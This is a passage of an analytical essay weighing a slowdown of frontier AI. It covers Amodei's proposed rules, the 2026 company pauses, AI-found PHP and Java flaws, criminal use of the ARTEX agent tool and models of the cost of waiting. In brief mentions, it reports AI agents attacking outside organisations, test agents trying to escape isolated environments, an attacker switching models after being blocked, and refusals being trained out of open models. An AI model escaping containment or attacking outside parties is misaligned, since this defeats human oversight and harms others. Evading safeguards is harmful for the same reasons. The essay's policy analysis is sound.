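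They would accept a one-country ban on superintelligence because they think nobody can control it, so nobody gains by having it. On that view, a country takes a serious security risk by forgoing ordinary AI but none by forgoing superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

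A conditional agreement restrains nobody until it takes effect, so a country that wants more time can delay joining. Legislators would also have to define where precursors end and superintelligence begins, which is hard because the same chips and methods can lead to both.

### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that the evaluators could check training methods as well as finished models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where such cooperation raises legal problems. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

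*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises the levels of global agreement that Amodei considers. They run from bans on particular dangerous uses, through testing for severe risks and a global standards body, to a possible speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei thinks a broad limit on AI progress would be much harder, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous. Any agreement would need strong verification, or else be narrow enough that cheating could not bring an existential military advantage.

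Until then, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He also wants tighter controls on chips and better security at AI companies, which he thinks could widen the lead over three to five years and so allow more caution. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a growing American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time and tempt it to act against Taiwan or American AI projects. He also calls Amodei inconsistent for fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei does mention that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, but his military argument works only if they don't.

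In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for an American law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the principles.

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
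- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** For 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to limits on compute, but he suggests no levels.

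The speed limit is the most specific of the five. It aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are uncertain medians and assume that the rule covers every small improvement. A delay of that size would be slightly shorter than most estimates of the American lead.

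### Too weak, self-interested or unworkable

Lifland supports much of the plan but thinks it is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead. If he is right, no slowdown can be both long enough for safety and short enough to meet Amodei's condition unless China joins in. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. His proposal addresses the fear of falling behind better than an open-ended pause does, but it relies on a government restarting research in time.

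Mowshowitz worries more about enforcement than about the length. A company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking the exercise seriously, and he doesn't see how audits would be enforced. He adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Other critics distrust Dario Amodei, who proposed the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside auditors would come from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that the plan doesn't explain how to keep the officials overseeing AI in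 check, and that regulating large companies lets them write the rules. These objections are good reasons to want independent evaluators and public oversight, but they don't show that the rules are wrong. Rules that apply only to frontier companies would also burden Anthropic more than a small competitor.

The practical doubts are harder to answer. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which is a problem for a law that stops models at certain capability levels. The discussion also points out that the plan relies heavily on one trusted evaluator, the research organisation METR. Limits on compute are easier to check, but they become less effective as methods improve. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports preparing now to pace AI development, but leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the harms,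 especially if governments regulate badly.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after their agents attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* describes its August pause, and the Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the details of its September pause.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
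|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced 18 August | It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic | Riskier kinds of training, and outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the training, reported 31 August | It announced further delays in November |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it trusted new safeguards | It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
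| Anthropic | Pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | It will extend the delay if its safety work falls short |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | The hold was in force on 30 November |

These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks without losing that position. They are weak evidence about longer or joint pauses, because each company acted alone and chose its own conditions for resuming. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the most deliberate, since Amodei says no incident caused it, but Diario TI reports that he calls its measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

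Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic had already dropped a firmer pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Amodei sets the same condition for countries, but it is even more restrictive for companies because their leads are shorter. Anthropic's later delay went beyond what the new policy seemed to require, but competitors can't rely on restraint that a company may end whenever it likes.

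Governments have promised little more. In September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that the United States announced a regular dialogue with China that month and a channel for reporting AI incidents to it, with another exchange due by November. In his November essay Amodei welcomed the channel as a step towards cooperation.

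Beijing's reaction shows that the next step may be hard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily called the American companies' plan an attempt to blunt China's progress. But the newspaper also supported the dialogue and said the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. A hotline is easy to accept because neither side gives up any capability. Even the most modest agreement on Amodei's list, a ban on particular dangerous uses, would require more from both sides.

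## AI-armed attackers and the defenders' need for AI

An agreement between the United States and China would not stop a criminal from using AI models that already exist. Attackers can download an open model, trick a closed one into helping them, steal one or, if they work for a government, train their own. Many security practitioners conclude that defenders need equal or better models and need them first. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, goes further and argues that the only way to keep defenders' tools ahead of attackers' is to ensure that frontier development continues.

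Someone can agree that defenders should get the best available models first without agreeing that developers should build better ones sooner. In the autumn of 2026, researchers used AI to find serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on, and the aftermath is a good test of how much the argument supports.

### From discovery to repair

When well-meaning researchers find a flaw in widely used software, they first tell its maintainers privately. The maintainers write and test a fix, called a patch, while everyone involved keeps the flaw secret under an embargo. The maintainers then publish the patch with a warning, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

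AI helps defenders find software flaws, judge their severity and draft repairs. Attackers can use it to find the same flaws, but it is easier for them to work from a published patch. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, told Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology that attackers compare the patched software with the old version to learn what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Making that comparison once took rare skill, and AI now does it in a fraction of the time. Yet according to Antani, half of the flaws on the US government's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities are still unpatched two months after notification.

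Suppose a patch comes out on day P and a company installs it on day I. Attackers can strike from day A, when they find the flaw themselves, or from day P + R, where R is the number of days they need to find it by studying the patch. The company is exposed for I − min(A, P + R) days, or not at all if that number is negative. The numbers in the table below are invented, and days are counted from when defenders find the flaw. Each row adds one change to the row above.

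| Change | Patch released | Patch installed | Attack possible | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers study the patch by hand | 60 | 90 | 74 | 16 |
| Attackers study it with AI | 60 | 90 | 61 | 29 |
| Attackers also find the flaw themselves on day 40 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Defenders use AI to write the patch in half the time | 30 | 60 | 31 | 29 |
| The company installs it within a day | 30 | 31 | 31 | 0 |

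Better AI for defenders cuts the exposure from 50 days to 29, because the patch comes out before attackers find the flaw on their own. The remaining 29 days come from slow installation, which a model that is better at finding flaws doesn't speed up.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both let selected defenders use some powerful models before the public can. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing with Mythos Preview, the model that helped the makers of Firefox fix many bugs. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pairs its models with human experts who audit important software, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. On 5 November, OpenAI also released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security clients.

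ITPro's *Java4Shell* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber has found 81 new flaws in Firefox and developed working attacks for almost 950 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The figures don't include how many of these flaws have been fixed. If the Firefox figure is right, a newer model found many flaws that remained after months of work with Mythos Preview. Some of them may be in newer code, but otherwise this is good evidence that defenders gain from further progress in frontier AI. It is also a reason to doubt that fixing every flaw one generation of models can find will protect a program from the next generation.

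### The PHP flaws

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites, including Wikipedia. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that its maintainers had known about two serious weaknesses since at least 2024, but that work on a repair stalled because each proposed fix had drawbacks. The weaknesses also seemed too hard to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes a researcher at the security company Wiz who said the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". In August 2026, researchers at the security startup Calif built working attacks with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. OpenAI and Wiz later found the weaknesses independently.

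The maintainers and their partners spent more than ten weeks preparing a patch, but others learned of the flaw before its release. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes an Amazon report of an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the public announcement. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaw. A security company also broke the embargo by accident, and the maintainers rushed out the patch on 21 October.

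Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by that night. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

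But few of these attacks seem to have worked. Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose owners had left the administration pages open to the internet. To work, an attack needed details of each server that are hard to learn from outside, and Cloudflare had begun blocking attacks about nine hours before the announcement, even for non-paying customers. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) writes that website owners largely escaped a wave of mass hacks. The count of break-ins may still rise, since attackers could have stolen passwords without taking over a server.

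This is the best case so far for giving defenders strong AI early. Researchers found a way to exploit the flaws before criminals are known to have done so, and Cloudflare's customers had some protection before attacks surged. The AI's work was done in August, but people and institutions caused delays, starting with the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant for a new security team in May, but it was still short of people a few months later.

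Many websites also ran versions of PHP that the maintainers no longer support. Protos reports that the official patches initially did not cover more than a third of PHP sites, while Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of installations were on unsupported versions. Volunteers and companies adapted the patch for some older versions. By one estimate, more than 800,000 internet hosts run versions so old that they will never get a fix.

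### The Java flaw and a week of outages

Less than a month later, Calif announced a serious flaw in Java, a language that about 90% of the largest American companies use. Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that one researcher directed an AI agent at the most complicated parts of the software. Most of its early findings were useless, but he kept prompting it until it flagged the flaw. Finding the flaw took about an hour, and producing the first working attack took another two. The AI costs totaled less than $200.

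Calif used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had released less than two weeks earlier and only to approved clients, so most attackers could not simply have repeated the work. Calif warned governments and large companies before disclosing the flaw publicly, and did not publish its attacks on specific products. Oracle released a patch on 17 November. Financial Express' *What is Java4Shell* found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, and explained that each product would need a separate attack. This slows mass attacks but does not protect a company that an attacker has chosen to target. Calif's chief executive expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for another five to ten years.

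Oracle's November update fixed 655 flaws across its products. Administrators have to test such updates before installing them, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, several banks and the National Security Agency. The Cato Institute attributes the outages at the banks and the National Security Agency to a rapid succession of patches for flaws that AI had found, and some of the others to routine faults. It gives no source for this. Oracle's Java patch can't have caused most of the outages, because it came out on the last day of the period. If Cato is right about the banks, though, faster patching can itself harm security, and AI could reduce that harm by testing patches more thoroughly.

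### What criminals did with AI

ARTEX is a free program that an anonymous developer released in July 2026 for security teams to test their own systems. It has no AI model of its own, so an operator connects it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, names a target and a goal, and leaves a group of AI agents to divide up the work. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, health care and other sectors. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

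WOKV's *What is ARTEX* reports the FBI's finding that attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal information of 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI also found that some attacks took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. In another attack, ARTEX made more than 111,000 attempts in a day to log in to accounts on Microsoft's online services, and Microsoft saw none succeed.

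Nobody knows how widely criminals use ARTEX. The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted it at some point, and the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 with a control panel open to the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* notes that about 650 of those panels sat in two blocks of identical machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and other copies are hidden inside private networks.

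Check Point also found ten ARTEX systems whose owners had left their databases exposed, which let it read what the agents had done. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against cryptocurrency targets in which the operator set 292 objectives and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages without further prompting. The agents found serious weaknesses, but the campaign earned nothing. They sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a successful theft.

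Most of the ten systems used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. One operator switched to a more permissive Chinese model after being blocked by the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But safeguards don't always stop an attacker. The security company CrowdStrike found that the hackers in the South Korean campaign used Claude alongside ARTEX. Big Technology reports that another group used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America.

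Attackers can get capable AI, but these criminals did not need the best models. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says the tools have found no new kinds of flaw. The tools do what human hackers do, but faster and against more targets. Defenders could stop many such attacks with existing models and ordinary security. Government hackers may want better tools, but even they use public ones. Microsoft linked ARTEX to a Chinese state-aligned group that compromised customers of the software company ConnectWise.

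### Teaching AI agents to hack

In February 2026, before most of these events, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argued that defenders have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. An attack tailored to one victim took so much work that criminals reserved it for valuable targets. AI makes such attacks cheap enough to try on everyone. In an invented example, an attack costs $1,000 in labour and a success brings in $5,000, so a criminal has to succeed one time in five to break even. If AI reduces the cost to $1, one success in 5,000 is enough. Agents that usually fail can therefore still be dangerous, although a campaign that earns nothing loses money however cheap the attacks are.

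Zhuo and colleagues don't expect safeguards on models to prevent this. Developers remove dangerous material from training data, train models to refuse harmful requests, filter their answers and control who can use them. But a model that can reason about software may work out an attack that was never in its training data, and it may carry out a harmful plan as a series of steps that each look harmless. Anyone who downloads an open model can also train it to stop refusing.

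They want defenders to build AI agents that attack, to learn how real attacks will happen. Researchers would first develop tests that cover every stage of an attack, then train agents on simulated networks, where success is easy to measure. These agents would stay inside isolated, closely monitored networks, and developers would use the agents' discoveries to train separate defensive agents that can only detect and repair flaws. Only the defensive agents would be released to the public.

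The paper considers three reasons to doubt its case:

- **Training may be too hard.** Good data on complex attacks is scarce, and in early 2026 agents still used specialist security tools badly. Restricting the finished agents to responsible users would be harder still. The paper accepts both difficulties and proposes strict controls on access.
- **Criminals may not adopt AI**, because it is unreliable and they need to avoid detection. Zhuo and colleagues reply that criminals have adopted imperfect tools before once these made attacks cheaper. The spread of ARTEX a few months later supports them.
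- **AI progress may stall**, so that existing safeguards remain good enough. They consider it reckless to plan on that, and point out that existing models already strain current defences.

The last of these treats slower progress as something that might happen to defenders, and doesn't consider that governments might choose it to give defenders time to catch up. So the paper doesn't answer the case for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Its proposal doesn't require faster frontier development either, since developers could train specialised security agents from models they already have.

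The main weakness of having defenders train AI agents to attack is that they may fail to contain the agents, which would make the problem worse. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI moved the training of its frontier models offline after agents it was testing tried to escape their isolated environments.

### Whether progress caused the problem

As far as anyone knew, the PHP weaknesses were harmless until AI became good enough to exploit them. The models that helped defenders in October had also made the emergency possible. Security professionals call that month "Black October", and Big Technology describes them as exhausted because flaws emerge faster than many of them can patch. A laboratory can take credit for discovering hundreds of flaws, but the work of installing the fixes falls to others, such as a hospital's three-person technical team.

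Supporters of rapid development reply that the flaws were already there, and that attackers would eventually have found them with another developer's model. This is a good reply if other developers would have progressed just as quickly anyway. But if they advance partly by learning from American models, each American advance also means attackers can find the next set of flaws sooner.

The defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have comparable models. For cyber skills, that is about four to seven months if the British estimate is right. PHP's maintainers and their partners spent more than ten weeks on the patch. Website owners would then have less than seven weeks to install it before attackers had a similar model if the head start was four months, or less than twenty weeks if it was seven. Sites that never update would remain vulnerable in either case. In this case the secret leaked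 first, so the lag of open models hardly mattered.

Developing frontier models faster does not automatically lengthen this head start. If open models remain five months behind, defenders still have five months, but they may have more flaws to repair in that time. Withholding a powerful model from the public while defenders use it does lengthen the head start, provided the model doesn't leak, but that is a form of restraint. The defensive argument therefore supports a staggered release more than a faster one.

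Whether AI helps defenders in the long run may depend on how many serious flaws are left to find. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy told WIRED that there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If he is right, defenders can eventually clear the backlog, and attackers will then find it harder to break in than they did before AI. But if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, as seems to have happened with Firefox, the backlog will keep returning as long as models keep improving.

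### Defences that still work

Companies can also protect themselves in ways that don't depend on having the best AI. One of the oldest is to leave decoys, such as fake login details, inside a network and raise an alarm when somebody opens them. Horizon3 tested this method, and The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that 21 AI models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, fell for the decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. If an attacker came across three decoys and each worked independently at those rates, a human would avoid all three about 25% of the time and an AI about 1%.

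In practice the chances are probably not independent, since an attacker who recognises one decoy is likely to suspect the next. Antani told Kantrowitz that the models often noted that a file might be a trap and opened it anyway, which sounds like a habit that further training could correct. He also gave a 92% figure for AI, without explaining how it relates to the 78.5%. Horizon3 has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells AI that tests companies' defences by attacking them. It raised $250 million in August 2026 and sponsored the interview with Kantrowitz. Its results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

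Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singaporean security company, also found weaknesses in AI attackers when it tested ten frontier models, and it released the results in August. All of them broke into its test system, which Ensign considered trivial, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. The best American models had done much better in the joint British and American tests, where they usually completed most of an attack on a simulated company. But that company's network had no active defenders, and Antani argues that AI is far weaker against an actively defended network.

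But real networks are often poorly defended. The firewall maker Palo Alto Networks investigated an attack in which one person used frontier AI to break into a company's network in under ten hours. It estimated that without AI, the attack would have taken several people about two weeks. A company that checks its alarms once a day would notice such an attack too late, even if the intruder had opened every decoy.

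After using frontier models on its own code as part of Glasswing, Cloudflare argued that the design of the system around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch. Cloudflare sells products for this purpose, but the PHP attacks support its claim, because the confirmed break-ins mainly involved administration pages that should not have been open to the internet. Security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that companies should assume unknown flaws exist, limit what an attacker can gain from any one of them, patch automatically, and keep track of the software they run. He said this advice isn't new, but most organizations don't follow it.

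Basic defences therefore weaken the claim that defenders must always have the newest model, but they don't remove the need for AI. A company that faces thousands of automated attacks a minute probably needs automated help sorting through its alarms, and somebody still has to find flaws in software such as PHP before attackers do.

### Biology

The case for arming defenders with AI is weaker in biology, because finding a danger there doesn't quickly lead to a defence. A software patch costs almost nothing to copy and closes the hole once installed. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020, but testing it and getting American approval took until December. People in many poorer countries waited much longer for any vaccine. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only days. To help much, AI would have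 to speed up trials, manufacturing and delivery.

Attackers also face delays because they need a laboratory and some expertise, but AI may provide part of that expertise. Big Technology cites an Anthropic report that a scientist used Claude to plan research on mutations that could make bird flu more transmissible. If attackers and defenders gained such help at the same time, the attackers might be ready first.

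The plan to train AI agents to attack also transfers badly from software to biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can usually repair it, but one who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous may have no treatment to offer, and the discovery could leak. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to withhold dangerous biological capabilities from nearly everyone than to give them to defenders early. Governments can prepare defences that work against many pathogens, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, better ventilation and stocks of protective masks. Most of these depend more on money and organisation than on better AI models.

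### When defenders need a faster frontier

In software, the events of 2026 strongly support giving defenders early access to the best existing models. They support at least as strongly paying people to write, test and install patches. The PHP Foundation, for example, had a much greater need for more staff than for a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol.

To conclude that developers should also advance the frontier faster, an advocate would have to show that several conditions hold:

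- Attackers would reach the next level of capability about as soon even if the leading developers slowed down.
- Existing models, used more widely and with better tools, would miss flaws that the attackers' next models could find.
- Defenders would get each new model first, and for long enough to install the resulting patches.

The Firefox figures give some support to the second condition. The third fails for the many websites that run unsupported software, although firewalls can protect some of them. The first is most plausible for a government with its own laboratories and much less plausible for criminals, who mostly use models that others have made available.

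A pause at the frontier would not let criminals who rely on open models get ahead of defenders, because defenders can download those models too. The pause would use up the defenders' head start, but meanwhile they could repair the flaws that current models have already found. A state that secretly kept training better models could overtake the defenders, and how soon would depend on how far behind the frontier it was when the pause began.

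## Other catastrophes and the cost of waiting

Even if no rival state wanted advanced AI and no criminal could get it, people would still face pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Advanced AI might protect them from these dangers, so giving it up could leave them less safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. An untreated patient has a small chance of dying every day, and these chances add up. Surgery may kill the patient at once, but it could add many healthy years. The best time to operate depends on how dangerous the disease and the operation are, and on whether a better surgeon will be available later.

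### Two kinds of risk

Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe a society faces while it stays in its present condition. Transition risk is the one-time chance of catastrophe in moving to a new condition, here the arrival of advanced AI. Bostrom drew this distinction, in slightly different terms, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Nuclear arsenals create a background risk because each year they exist brings another chance of war. Launching a superintelligence that nobody can control is a transition risk. Developers can postpone or reduce it, and it doesn't build up while they wait.

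In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

- Natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes: 1 in 10,000
- Nuclear war: 1 in 1,000
- Engineered pandemics: 1 in 30
- AI with goals that conflict with human values: 1 in 10

These are Ord's judgements, not measurements. The evidence is best for natural disasters. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 in any year, based on past disasters and on how long other mammals have survived. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics, which contribute nearly all the risk on Ord's list apart from AI.

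The list also leaves out disasters from which humanity would recover. A war that killed 100 million people would be an enormous failure of security, and a government could reasonably include it in the background risk. But it should then include smaller AI disasters in the transition risk too.

### When waiting pays

The surgeon's question has a mathematical answer, which Binder (2021) derives in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Suppose that a society faces a background risk of d a year and launches superintelligence after T years of preparation, when the transition risk is p(T). If a successful launch ends the background risk, the chance of surviving both is

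e^(−dT) × (1 − p(T)).

Differentiating this with respect to T shows that waiting improves the chance of survival as long as p falls by more than d(1 − p) per year. Another year of safety work lowers p, but the wait also adds the background risk d. That risk is multiplied by 1 − p because a catastrophe during the wait changes the outcome only if the launch would have succeeded.

In an example with invented numbers, p, the chance that launching advanced AI is fatal, starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. An immediate launch therefore gives an 80% chance of survival. The best delay depends on the background risk.

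| Background risk a year | Best delay | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural disasters only) | About 98 years | Over 99.9% |
| 0.035% (Ord's figures for natural disasters, nuclear war and engineered pandemics) | About 40 years | 98% |
| 0.1% | About 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | About 8 years | 84% |

Asteroids and supervolcanoes therefore provide almost no reason to hurry. An advocate of speed who appeals to other catastrophes has to rely on human-made dangers and think them much more likely than Ord does.

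The best delay also depends on how fast safety work reduces the transition risk. With a background risk of 0.1%, the best delay is about 14 years if the transition risk falls by 30% a year, because the work is soon done, and about 79 years if it falls by only 1% a year. If waiting does not lower the transition risk at all, the best delay is zero.

Nobody knows how fast p would fall, so it matters how much harm a wrong guess would do. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years raises the chance of survival from 80% to 92% if safety work succeeds at the assumed rate, and lowers it to 79% if the work achieves nothing. With a background risk of 1% a year, the same delay raises it to 84% or lowers it to 72%. Someone who doubts that safety work will succeed should therefore still be willing to wait if the background risk is low, but has much less reason to if it is high.

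Binder also points out that if the background risk never falls towards zero, it will eventually destroy humanity, so launching is better than never launching, however dangerous the launch is. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but that destruction may be a long way off. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has an even chance of surviving almost 700 years.

Governments may launch advanced AI too early because they care mainly about their own survival. Suppose a government expecting a nuclear attack puts its own background risk at 1% a year, while humanity's is 0.1%. It would launch once the transition risk fell to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until that risk reached 1%.

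### Whether growth makes people safer

Trammell, an economist, and Aschenbrenner, an investor, ask more broadly whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If a society spends 40 years at a level where the yearly risk is 0.2%, it has about an 8% chance of catastrophe during that time. If it spends only 20 years there, the chance is about 4%.

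Faster progress helps in this model if technology eventually becomes safe, but if it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. A catastrophe is also certain if progress stops for good at a dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then than now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

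They expect progress to make people safer because a rich society loses little by giving up some consumption and has more to protect. The yearly risk of existential catastrophe may therefore rise while people are poor and fall once they can afford strict precautions, which the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In a simulation where the yearly risk is now 0.1%, it begins to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, stopping all technological progress for ten years would lower it by about as much, so even that would be worthwhile if it made humanity one percentage point more likely to survive AI.

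The model also fits AI badly in some ways, because all technologies in it speed up or slow down together, whereas an AI pause affects only one. Supporters of rapid development reply that AI may soon drive most innovation, so stopping it would hold back nearly everything else. That concern is reasonable for a ban lasting generations, but other research would continue during a pause of a year or two.

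Much of the danger from AI comes from creating something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when risk comes from developing technologies, complete stagnation is safest. If each invention carries a fixed risk, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk. If making several discoveries at once is especially dangerous, faster progress increases the total. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that when dangerous technology already exists, the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

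2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes this to mean that a pause merely prolongs people's exposure to danger. That doesn't follow, because a safest speed above zero rules out stopping AI development forever but may still be slower than companies' current pace.

The expected fall in risk also depends on governments responding sensibly. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of the research, objected that fear of conquest can lead states to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb fits that objection, since the United States was then the richest country in the world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that safety spending may never come if an AI's values are fixed before anyone recognises the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results are not an argument against regulating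 risky technologies, because growth in their model makes people safer partly by leading to strict regulation sooner.

### What people would accept in exchange

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept for the benefits of AI. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. With these numbers, that is true until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption.

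How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, without limit. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption can improve life only up to a limit. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

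Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time danger, much like the transition risk. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in this model.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a great deal of it. Jones explains that extinction and death rates are "in the same units" because both determine how long people can expect to live, so there is no ceiling on the value of lowering either.

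The same reasoning applies to preventing catastrophes. Halving the death rate means cutting it from 1% a year to 0.5%, far more than most people expect to gain from preventing pandemics and wars that could end civilisation. If AI only removed a background risk of 0.1% a year, lowering the death rate from 1% to 0.9%, Jones's formula with γ at 2 would give an acceptable risk of about 10%. That is twice what growth alone would justify, but much less than the 29% that depends on a medical revolution.

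Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the results show that some pauses are worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. They should accept less risk than his table suggests.

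### Counting the people alive now

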